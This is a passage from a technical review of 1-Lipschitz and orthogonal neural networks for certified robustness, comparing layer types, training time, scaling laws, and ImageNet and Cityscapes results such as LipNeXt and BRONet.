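Of these, only the block that splits the channels preserves the gradient's length whenever f does. The third multiplies the length by √(1 + α²)/(1 + |α|) if the gradients from its two branches are perpendicular. With α = 1, 0.4% of the length remains after 16 blocks, compared with 7% for α = 0.2. A small α therefore makes deep networks easier to train, but each block then changes its input less.

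The accuracy lost to these substitutes is largely unknown. The ablation by Serrurier and colleagues varies only the loss, and Boissin and colleagues describe their components without measuring how each affects accuracy. Adding centring and averaged shortcuts to an otherwise ordinary network, as in the factorial design described earlier, would isolate their effects. The networks in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* use no normalisation, and one still exceeds 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is some indirect evidence that normalisation is dispensable.

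### Seven layers with equal training time

The main study of training time is the final version of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Prach, Brau and colleagues (CVPR 2024). They trained networks with seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer for 2, 10 and 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than the other three datasets. The networks came in up to four sizes (XS, S, M and L), with about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters for most of the layers.

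All the networks stack convolutions with GroupSort2 activations and have no skip connections or batch normalisation. They use the same optimiser and the same loss, cross-entropy with an offset of about 0.40, which is twice the offset needed to certify a radius of 36/255. Prach and colleagues compared the networks' clean accuracy, CRA, training time, inference time, and memory use during training and inference.

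The layers differ greatly in speed. This table gives the number of CIFAR-10 epochs that fit into two hours.

| Layer | How it stays 1-Lipschitz | Epochs, size XS | Epochs, size M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Rescales the weights until their norm is at most 1 | 837 | 367 |
| CPL | Residual form given above | 836 | 522 |
| SLL | Combines CPL with AOL's rescaling | 735 | 353 |
| SOC | Exponential of an antisymmetric convolution, as a sum of repeated convolutions | 371 | 201 |
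| Cayley | Cayley transform at each spatial frequency | 356 | 70 |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) at each spatial frequency, by ten steps of Newton's method | 222 | 11 |
| BCOP | Li and colleagues' product of small orthogonal pieces | 127 | 94 |

The next table shows clean accuracy and CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 for each layer and time limit, using the model size with the highest CRA.

| Layer | 2 hours: clean / CRA | 10 hours: clean / CRA | 24 hours: clean / CRA |
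|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 73.1% / 60.3% | 77.0% / 66.0% | 76.9% / 66.3% |
| CPL | 74.3% / 61.6% | 76.4% / 64.7% | 76.8% / 65.2% |
| LOT | 73.5% / 59.6% | 75.2% / 62.7% | 76.6% / 64.6% |
| SLL | 72.9% / 59.8% | 74.4% / 61.5% | 75.3% / 62.8% |
| AOL | 70.9% / 57.9% | 73.0% / 61.0% | 73.7% / 61.5% |
| BCOP | 71.8% / 57.9% | 73.6% / 59.9% | 74.6% / 61.5% |
| Cayley | 71.9% / 58.1% | 73.5% / 60.2% | 74.2% / 61.1% |

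CPL is best after two hours and SOC after ten. Increasing training time from 2 to 10 hours raises clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 points, and increasing it from 10 to 24 hours adds at most 1.4. The best SOC network hardly improves between 10 and 24 hours, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain much of its remaining error. Prach and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay from two-hour trials, so the long runs might have done a little better with other settings.

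Training time matters more for larger networks and harder datasets. The largest SLL network's clean accuracy rises from 56.7% after two hours of training to 74.3% after 24. On TinyImageNet, with the best size chosen as before, the extra 22 hours add 3.5 to 7.6 points. The ranking also depends on the dataset, with LOT best on TinyImageNet and CPL best on Imagenette.

Some networks failed to train. Small CPL networks on CIFAR-100 trained normally in the two-hour runs, but the 10-hour and 24-hour runs ended at 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Prach and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors and a high sensitivity to the starting weights. The largest BCOP network they report for Imagenette also ended at chance level.

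Prach and colleagues found no evidence that AOL, CPL and SLL perform worse because they can shrink gradients. They conclude that layers with a shortcut built into their formula (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally do better. This holds on CIFAR-10 except for LOT, but SLL ties for last place on CIFAR-100 and is next to last on TinyImageNet. On Imagenette, both SLL and SOC certify fewer images than BCOP and AOL, which have no shortcut. The layers also differ in speed and in how they limit the weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shortcut.

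Prach and colleagues show how sensitive a constrained network's accuracy is to training time, which helps in interpreting other comparisons. Although they measured the speed and memory use of ordinary convolutions, their accuracy tables include only constrained networks, so the study cannot show an accuracy gap.

### Equal epochs and equal hours

Which of two layers performs better can depend on whether they are trained for the same number of epochs or the same number of hours. At size M, LOT completes about 130 epochs in 24 hours and reaches a CRA of 58.7%. AOL completes 367 epochs in two hours and reaches 57.0%. LOT is therefore better for a given number of epochs, since AOL would presumably do worse if it stopped at 130. But if AOL also trains for 24 hours, it reaches 61.0%, which is higher than LOT's CRA.

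The same problem arises between constrained and unconstrained networks. If the three- to sixfold longer training time of OTNNs is per epoch, and an ordinary network completes 200 epochs in ten hours, its OTNN counterpart would need 30 to 60 hours. In ten hours, the OTNN would complete only 33 to 67 epochs.

The results of Prach and colleagues suggest how much the choice between equal epochs and equal hours matters. Cutting training from ten hours to two, a fivefold reduction within the range for OTNNs, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly two to four points. The 2.4-fold cut from 24 hours to ten lowered it by about one point or less. Switching from equal epochs to equal hours would therefore widen a typical gap by a few points if training is short and by less if it is long. This estimate is rough because OTNNs use a different loss and ordinary networks may respond differently to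 extra time.

On ImageNet, the OTNN trained for 40 epochs, which by the same reading took as long as 120 to 240 epochs of an ordinary ResNet50. So the OTNN may have had too few epochs to finish learning, even though it used plenty of computing time. More epochs might have reduced its eight-point gap, but they would have made training take even longer.

### Training has become faster

The three- to sixfold slowdown depends partly on batch size, because larger batches reduce the share of time spent on orthogonalisation. Methods that work at each spatial frequency, such as Cayley and LOT, take longer to prepare their weights when images are larger, but BCOP and AOL do not.

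Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues use this in their adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), which builds on BCOP but runs many of its steps in parallel. They timed it in a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-sized images.

| Convolution | Batch size | Training time relative to ordinary convolution | Inference time relative to ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 128 | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| AOC | 256 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
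| AOC | 512 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| BCOP | 128 | 2.85 | 1.25 |
| BCOP | 512 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Cayley | 128 | 4.27 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 128 | 4.86 | 8.55 |

AOC added 102 milliseconds per batch at a batch size of 128, but only about 70 at 256 and 512. Ordinary convolution took four times as long at 512 as at 128, so the 
relative overhead fell. The Orthogonium paper puts this overhead at no more than 13% at a batch size of 256, but the timings show 25% at 256 and 13% at 512. At either size, comparing networks on ImageNet after equal epochs now gives similar results to comparing them after equal hours.

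The faster version can lose accuracy in small networks. When Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues put AOC into Li and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 72.2% to 62.3%. Most of that network's convolution weights are in layers that halve the image size, and AOC gives those layers fewer parameters. Turning off one of the shortcuts in the computation brought accuracy back up to 71.8%, with a somewhat larger slowdown. A gap measured with an efficient implementation can therefore include accuracy lost to the implementation rather than to the Lipschitz constraint.

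Making each epoch faster also doesn't reduce the number of epochs needed. Boissin and colleagues say that training for certificates typically takes longer to converge. The robust ImageNet network described earlier trained for more than three times as many epochs as the accurate one.

### Cost at inference

A constrained network can be slow to train but just as fast as an ordinary one in use. The weights are fixed after training, so the program can compute the orthogonal matrix or filter once and store it. For AOL, BCOP and AOC, the result is an ordinary convolution. Serrurier and colleagues report similar inference costs for OTNNs and unconstrained networks. BCOP's extra time in the table probably comes from how it halves the image size, which involves moving pixels into additional channels.

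Other layers stay slower because they must do their extra work on each image. CPL and SLL apply two convolutions instead of one. Cayley and LOT must transform each image into spatial frequencies and back. Each term in SOC's approximation of its exponential requires another convolution, and SOC uses 5 terms in training and 12 at inference, where the certificate requires more precision. Orthogonium can instead combine the terms into one larger filter and store it, but Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues warn that large filters run less efficiently, which limits the gain.

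Computing the certificate takes almost no extra work, because the margin comes from the same scores as the prediction. Randomised smoothing, an alternative method that certifies a prediction by classifying many noisy copies of the image, can need up to 100,000 evaluations per image.

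## Whether certified accuracy needs larger networks and more data

A matched comparison is fair only if a certifiable network needs no more parameters or data than an ordinary one. There are theoretical reasons to doubt this, and in experiments certified accuracy has risen with both network size and the amount of data.

### A lower bound on the number of parameters

In general, a network needs about n parameters to fit n training examples, one for each equation it has to satisfy. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of values in each input. With high probability, every function f in a family with p parameters that fits the training labels to below the noise level satisfies

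Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The noise level σ² is the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot predict, and ε is how far the mean squared training error falls below it.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 1.5 million parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. Quadrupling the parameters would halve this minimum.

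The theorem has three main conditions:

- The labels contain noise, and the network fits some of it. Without noise, a small family could happen to contain a smooth function that is always right.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

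The proof relies on isoperimetry. If the inputs are random points of length about 1 in d dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its average by only about L/√d, which is 0.018 for L = 1 and d = 3,072. To match random labels of +1 and −1, the function must differ from its average by about 1 on many of the examples. The probability that one fixed function matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

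Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is close to the best possible. If the training inputs are at least a distance of 1 apart, one can place a smooth bump of the right sign around each. Describing the bumps takes n(d + 1) numbers, as many as storing every training input with its label.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded space, but its bound is only of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for some input distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the family's capacity. The original theorem uses squared error, but Das and colleagues extended it to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

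### What the theorem implies for two networks of equal width

Suppose both networks have more than n parameters but far fewer than nd. The unconstrained network can fit the noisy labels by becoming steep, but by the theorem, a network with a tight enough limit on its slope cannot fit them. The same width can therefore be ample for the unconstrained network but too small for the constrained one. Widening both would then help the constrained network more and shrink the accuracy gap.

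The number of parameters required depends on the radius to be certified. With labels of ±1, a Lipschitz constant of L gives a certified radius r of about 1/L, so the requirement becomes p ≥ ndr². The theorem assumes inputs of length about 1, and images are much longer than that. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.25, a typical image lies 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9, from the average image. A radius of 36/255 is therefore about 0.01 on the theorem's scale, which reduces the requirement from 154 million parameters to about 16,000. For a radius of 1 in pixel units, the requirement is about 800,000.

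This calculation is rough, but the theorem's constants, its logarithmic factors and the correlation between neighbouring pixels would all lower the requirement further. Most CIFAR-10 comparisons use networks with millions of parameters, so the theorem doesn't show that they are too small to certify a radius of 36/255. It also can't show that they are large enough, because it gives only a lower bound.

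Bubeck and Sellke's own estimate for ImageNet is much higher. They multiply 14 million images by an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, and get 10 to 100 billion parameters for a good robust model, though they call the discussion "highly speculative". The 14 million images are the full ImageNet collection. The usual 1,000-class benchmark has about 1.3 million training images, which reduces the estimate to a few billion parameters. They also cite a study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would reduce the benchmark estimate to about 50 million.

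The theorem also concerns fitting training labels, while the accuracy gap is measured on test images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the bound does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Stopping early may also help the network classify new images.

### Whether the trade-off is in the data

More parameters and more images can help only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem that has no such classifier. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. If η is 3/√d, each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average matches it more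 than 99% of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by 2η can reverse the weak features' means, so they point to the wrong class. With 10,000 weak features, 2η is only 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues proved that against this attacker, any classifier with an error rate of δ on unmodified inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unmodified inputs therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on unmodified inputs and under attack. More data doesn't remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the data distribution.

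This attacker is limited in the maximum norm, but Lipschitz networks usually certify robustness in Euclidean distance, where the example's conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a change of Euclidean length 6, whereas reversing the strong feature takes a length of only 2. The classifier that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate, and still 99.8% accurate against any Euclidean change of length 0.141. The example proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but it gives no reason to expect one for the networks in this comparison.

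Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in image classification. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class in four datasets, again in the maximum norm. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.220. The other three datasets gave similar results, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

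Yang and colleagues prove that the earlier argument about two separated classes also works for any number of classes and any measure of distance. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right, and no change to the input smaller than r can alter its answer. The classes in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed are not separated, because the bell curves overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

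Yang and colleagues measured the largest single-pixel difference between two images, and the Euclidean distance is at least that large. Their figure of 0.212 therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of 0.106, which is less than 36/255 (about 0.141). Real pairs of images differ in many pixels, so their Euclidean distances are almost certainly much larger, but the paper does not tabulate them.

The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues show that for some problems no classifier is both accurate and robust, and Yang and colleagues give good evidence that standard image datasets do not pose such problems. But constructing an accurate and robust classifier for these datasets requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. A network is trained on a finite sample, so it may fail to learn such a classifier even though one exists.

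Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that robust training fails to generalize to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unmodified training images but only 83.5% of unmodified test images, while ordinary training left a gap of only 6 points. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gaps. These networks had no Lipschitz constraint, so the results show a general problem with learning robustness.

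### About five points for each doubling of the data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks have the same problem. They first proved that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In their construction, each input is a corner of a high-dimensional cube plus one tiny extra feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each corner, and the sign of the extra feature also reveals that label.

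An ordinary classifier can classify every example correctly from the tiny feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule corner by corner. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses a cube with about 4.2 million corners. The examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners, and no learner can do better than guessing on the rest. A learner's robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6% on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

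To see whether real images behave like this, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. When they divided the number of images by k, they multiplied the number of epochs by k to keep the amount of computation the same. They used a network with 15 convolutions and a plain stack of eight dense layers, built from the AOL and CPL layers described earlier. Only the learning rate varied between settings.

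Each doubling of the data raised CRA at 36/255 by about 5 points. More computation on the same images helped much less, with diminishing returns. With long enough training, the dense network did about as well as the convolutional one, which is very different from ordinary image classification. The gain from more data also depends on the dataset. On MNIST it shrinks as CRA approaches 100%, and on CIFAR-100 it is small until the training set is fairly large.

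With all 50,000 images, CRA was about 62%. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take about 2.4 million images, and probably more. Prach and Lampert cite a network trained with a million extra images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. At the same rate, that network would have reached a CRA of about 84%, but it reached 78.1%. Generated images may help less than real ones, or the gain per doubling may already be shrinking.

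The networks were large enough to fit their training data. When trained without augmentation and with a large-margin loss, the dense network certified almost every training image at a radius of 1, seven times the usual test radius, but it did far worse on test images. The training result is consistent with the rough calculation above, which estimated that the theorem requires under a million parameters for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert add that much larger datasets would need larger networks.

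They also looked for features like the tiny one in their construction. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained networks on images that kept only some of these components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy, unconstrained network | CRA at 36/255, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
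| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components hold only 2% of the variance, yet an unconstrained network can classify 85% of test images from them. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy on these components is no better than guessing, because the differences between classes are too small to support a useful radius. With the 16 strongest components, the networks can fit the training images but generalize poorly to new ones.

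Part of the accuracy gap arises because an unconstrained network can use every feature that helps on new images, however faint, while a network that has to certify a radius must learn from the strong ones. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified images, and the other gave 76.8% with a CRA of 61.7%. Both networks had the same constraint, so the 16.4-point difference comes from requiring a certified radius, and more data should recover some of it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in networks without certificates. Robust self-training, which can add unlabeled images, improved both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

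### LiResNet and BRONet on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so it is a better test of whether larger networks help. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report a deterministic certificate there from a Lipschitz bound. It cites Bubeck and Sellke's theorem as a reason to build deeper networks. Earlier certified networks had gained nothing from extra depth on CIFAR-100.

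They traced part of the problem to residual blocks. The usual bound for a block x + g(x) is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) stretch the same input in the same direction, which is unlikely in high dimensions, and the overestimate multiplies from block to block. Their network, LiResNet, makes g a single convolution and applies the activation function after the addition. Because x + g(x) is then linear, they can merge it into one convolution and estimate its norm by power iteration. LiResNet uses the GloRo approach, described earlier, to keep the whole network's bound small, rather than fixing each layer's constant at 1.

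BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, uses orthogonal layers of the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a matrix with more rows than columns. This W reverses the part of a signal that lies in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest alone, so it preserves length. The formula is exact and needs no repeated approximation steps. A single layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric, but networks built from these layers did as well as those built from more general ones. The annealing loss described earlier was part of the same method.

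### LipNeXt

The largest certified networks so far are those of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. A LipNeXt block has no convolutions. At each position in the image it does the following:

1. It adds a learned number that marks the position.
2. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, moves a quarter of the resulting channels by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and multiplies by Rᵀ.
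3. It multiplies by another orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias, and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

The shifts replace convolutions for combining information from neighbouring positions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a single-channel convolution preserves the length of every input only if one of its weights is ±1 and the rest are zero, which makes it a shift. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its borders. Taking the absolute value of half the channels would be equivalent to GroupSort2 up to a rotation. After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions and uses these lengths to classify the image.

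LipNeXt also trains differently, storing the orthogonal matrix itself and multiplying it by a small rotation at each step instead of converting an ordinary matrix. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a series approximate it well, and once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. A LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

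The table shows the ImageNet results at 36/255.

| Network | Stored parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ (improved training) | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
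| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The larger LipNeXt has about 25 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained on the same real images. The extra parameters helped clean accuracy, which is 7.7 points higher, more than certified accuracy, which is 3.6 points higher. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points without increasing its size, leaving it half a point behind the larger LipNeXt.

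Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for a radius of 1. The 2-billion-parameter version reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA, and the 1-billion version reached 40.2% and 21.1%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Even for the largest LipNeXt, raising the target radius from 36/255 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

### Width and depth

To separate the effects of width and depth, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a series of LipNeXt networks on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and tested them at a radius of 1. The network in each row of the table has twice as many parameters as the one above it.

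| Stored parameters | 32 layers, varying width | Clean / CRA | Width 2,048, varying depth | Clean / CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | Width 1,024 | 40.5% / 22.9% | 8 layers | 30.7% / 22.4% |
| 128 million | Width 1,456 | 43.5% / 24.5% | 16 layers | 43.5% / 24.7% |
| 256 million | Width 2,048 | 45.8% / 26.2% | 32 layers | 45.8% / 26.2% |
| 512 million | Width 2,896 | 48.5% / 28.2% | 64 layers | 47.0% / 26.9% |
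| 1 billion | Width 4,096 | 51.7% / 30.0% | 128 layers | 47.5% / 26.8% |

Each time extra width doubled the network's size, clean accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points and CRA by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. This is the best evidence that the widths used in ordinary matched comparisons are too small for constrained networks on a large dataset. A width of 1,024 is already large for such comparisons, yet quadrupling it raised clean accuracy by 11.2 points.

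The results for depth are less reliable. In the table, the gains fade after 32 layers, and CRA slips slightly at 128. But Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also compared five network shapes, each with a billion parameters, and one has the same 128 layers and width of 2,048 as the network in the table. They report 50.1% clean accuracy and 28.9% CRA for it, which are 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than in the table, and don't explain the difference. If the higher figures are right, depth was still helping at 128 layers. The table's clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight layers also looks out of line with the CRA for that network and may be a misprint for 40.7%.

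Among the billion-parameter networks of different shapes, the one with 32 layers had the highest CRA, at 30.0%. The others ranged from 28.6% to 29.6%, so shape mattered much less than total size.

### Larger networks need more images

On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, extra parameters helped only at small radii.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
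|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

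Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered CRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say that even larger networks kept gaining clean accuracy while losing CRA. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the network learns large margins around its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Prach and Lampert's dense network showed an extreme form of the same effect. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, however, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters still raised CRA at every radius.

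Generated images had the opposite pattern, helping most at large radii, where a shortage of data does the most harm. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, they added 3.2 points of clean accuracy, 6.0 points of CRA at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. With these images, doubling the network again no longer lowered CRA at any radius. Prach and Lampert found that adding generated images without enlarging the network eventually stops helping. Network size and data therefore have to grow together, and an experiment that varies only one of them will underestimate its benefit.

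The network in the last row of the table has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, within 0.3 points of the unconstrained ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained, and it has certificates for 81.7% of the test images. But the ResNet-18 is far smaller and was trained on 50,000 real images. The generated images also carry information from outside CIFAR-10. According to Prach and Lampert, the researchers who made them filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. An unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same data, might again be much more accurate than the constrained one.

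### The missing unconstrained LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks. They did not train an unconstrained version, so they did not measure LipNeXt's accuracy gap at any size. The best available reference on ImageNet is the ResNet50 of Wightman and colleagues, which reached 80.4% accuracy with about 25 million parameters. The largest LipNeXt has over 80 times as many parameters and scores 23 percentage points lower, but the two networks have almost nothing in common, and LipNeXt was trained for certified accuracy.

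The width results show that constrained networks improve as they widen, but unconstrained networks usually do too, so without the unconstrained version we can't tell whether size closes the gap. If an unconstrained LipNeXt also gained 11 points between widths of 1,024 and 4,096, the gap would be the same at both, and the choice of width would not bias matched comparisons. If it gained only three, the gap would shrink by eight points, and a comparison at width 1,024 would greatly overstate the accuracy loss that remains in wider networks. The same uncertainty applies to the larger OTNN described earlier.

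The experiment would be fairly simple. One would replace R, Rᵀ and M with ordinary matrices, add any normalisation the network then needs, and train it at the same five widths on the same 400 classes. Orthogonality removes about half of the free parameters, so the LipNeXt of width 5,792 has about as many as an unconstrained version of width 4,096. Comparing it with unconstrained networks of widths 4,096 and 5,792 would separate the accuracy lost to having fewer free parameters from the accuracy lost to the constraint itself.

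## Matched comparisons in image segmentation and language models

Besides image classifiers, researchers have built Lipschitz constraints into segmentation networks, which label every pixel rather than the whole image, and into transformers, the networks behind language models. There are matched or nearly matched comparisons for both.

### Pixel accuracy and overlap on Cityscapes

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena and colleagues trained two versions of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, on Cityscapes, a set of city street photographs. One version used standard blocks and the other used 1-Lipschitz blocks. They tuned the constrained network for accuracy by training it at a high temperature.

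| Network | Pixel accuracy | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55% |
| 1-Lipschitz | 92.07% | 51.80% |
| Gap in points | 2.3 | 12.8 |

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) for one class is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to it. The mean IoU averages this over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

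Suppose 10,000 pixels of a million-pixel image show people. A network finds 5,000 of them and wrongly labels 1,000 other pixels as people. The IoU for people is 5,000/11,000, or 45%, but these mistakes lower pixel accuracy by only 0.6 points. The much larger gap in mean IoU suggests that the constrained network does worst on classes that cover few pixels. Some of these classes are among the most important for a driving system, so the 2.3-point gap in pixel accuracy is a poor measure of the constraint's effect.

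The two networks share an architecture, but the constrained one replaces batch normalisation with centring and scales down its sums and concatenations to maintain the Lipschitz bound. Massena and colleagues list only one set of training settings for Cityscapes, including 200 epochs and a learning rate of 0.001. If they used these settings for both networks, the settings may have suited one better than the other. They report one result for each network, so the variation between runs is unknown.

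### Certifying a whole segmentation

Massena and colleagues say that the accurate constrained network gives no meaningful certified accuracy at non-trivial radii, so the gaps in the table measure the effect of constrained blocks that provide no useful robustness guarantee. The same was true of the most accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

To obtain certificates, they trained with a temperature of 20, which multiplies the scores. The certificate has to cover many predictions at once. Each correctly labelled pixel has its own certified radius r, calculated from its margin as in classification. But the Lipschitz constant limits the change in the whole output, so an attack on several pixels must divide that change among them. To change the predicted labels of a set of pixels, an attack must be at least as large as the square root of the sum of their r². For an attack of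 size ε, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up r², starting with the smallest, until the total exceeds ε². If every radius were 0.01, for example, an attack of size 0.1 could change the labels of at most 100 pixels.

With this method, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% at a radius of 0.1 and 77.34% at 0.17. These radii lie on either side of 36/255 (about 0.141). Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the retrained network's clean accuracy is at most 12.6 points below the unconstrained network's 94.41%. The paper doesn't tabulate the exact gap.

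The usual radius of 36/255 is a weaker guarantee here than on CIFAR-10 because the images are much larger. A change of that length, spread evenly over the three million values of a 1,024-by-1,024 colour image, alters each value by about a fiftieth of a brightness level, compared with two-thirds of a level on a CIFAR-10 image.

The guarantee is also weak for small objects, because an attacker can direct the entire allowed change at them. For the class "person" on Cityscapes, the IoU is 47.4% without an attack, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and to 3.8% at 0.1. On a set of endoscopy images, the certificate at 0.1 guarantees only that the network misses at most 61% of polyp pixels. Real attacks may do less damage, since the calculation includes output changes that may be impossible to produce by changing the input.

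Massena and colleagues also certified an unconstrained DeepLabV3 with SegCertify, a randomised smoothing method. They trained this network on noisy images to prepare it for smoothing.

| Method | Network runs per image | Certified accuracy at 0.1 | Certified accuracy at 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 38.9% |
| SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | – |
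| SegCertify | 120 | – | 84.8% |

This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring the accuracy cost at a useful radius. With enough runs, the unconstrained network is 1.3 points ahead at a radius of 0.1 and 7.5 points ahead at 0.17. But SegCertify takes about a minute per image, compared with a tenth of a second for the constrained network, and its guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. SegCertify was also so slow that it was tested on only 100 images, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

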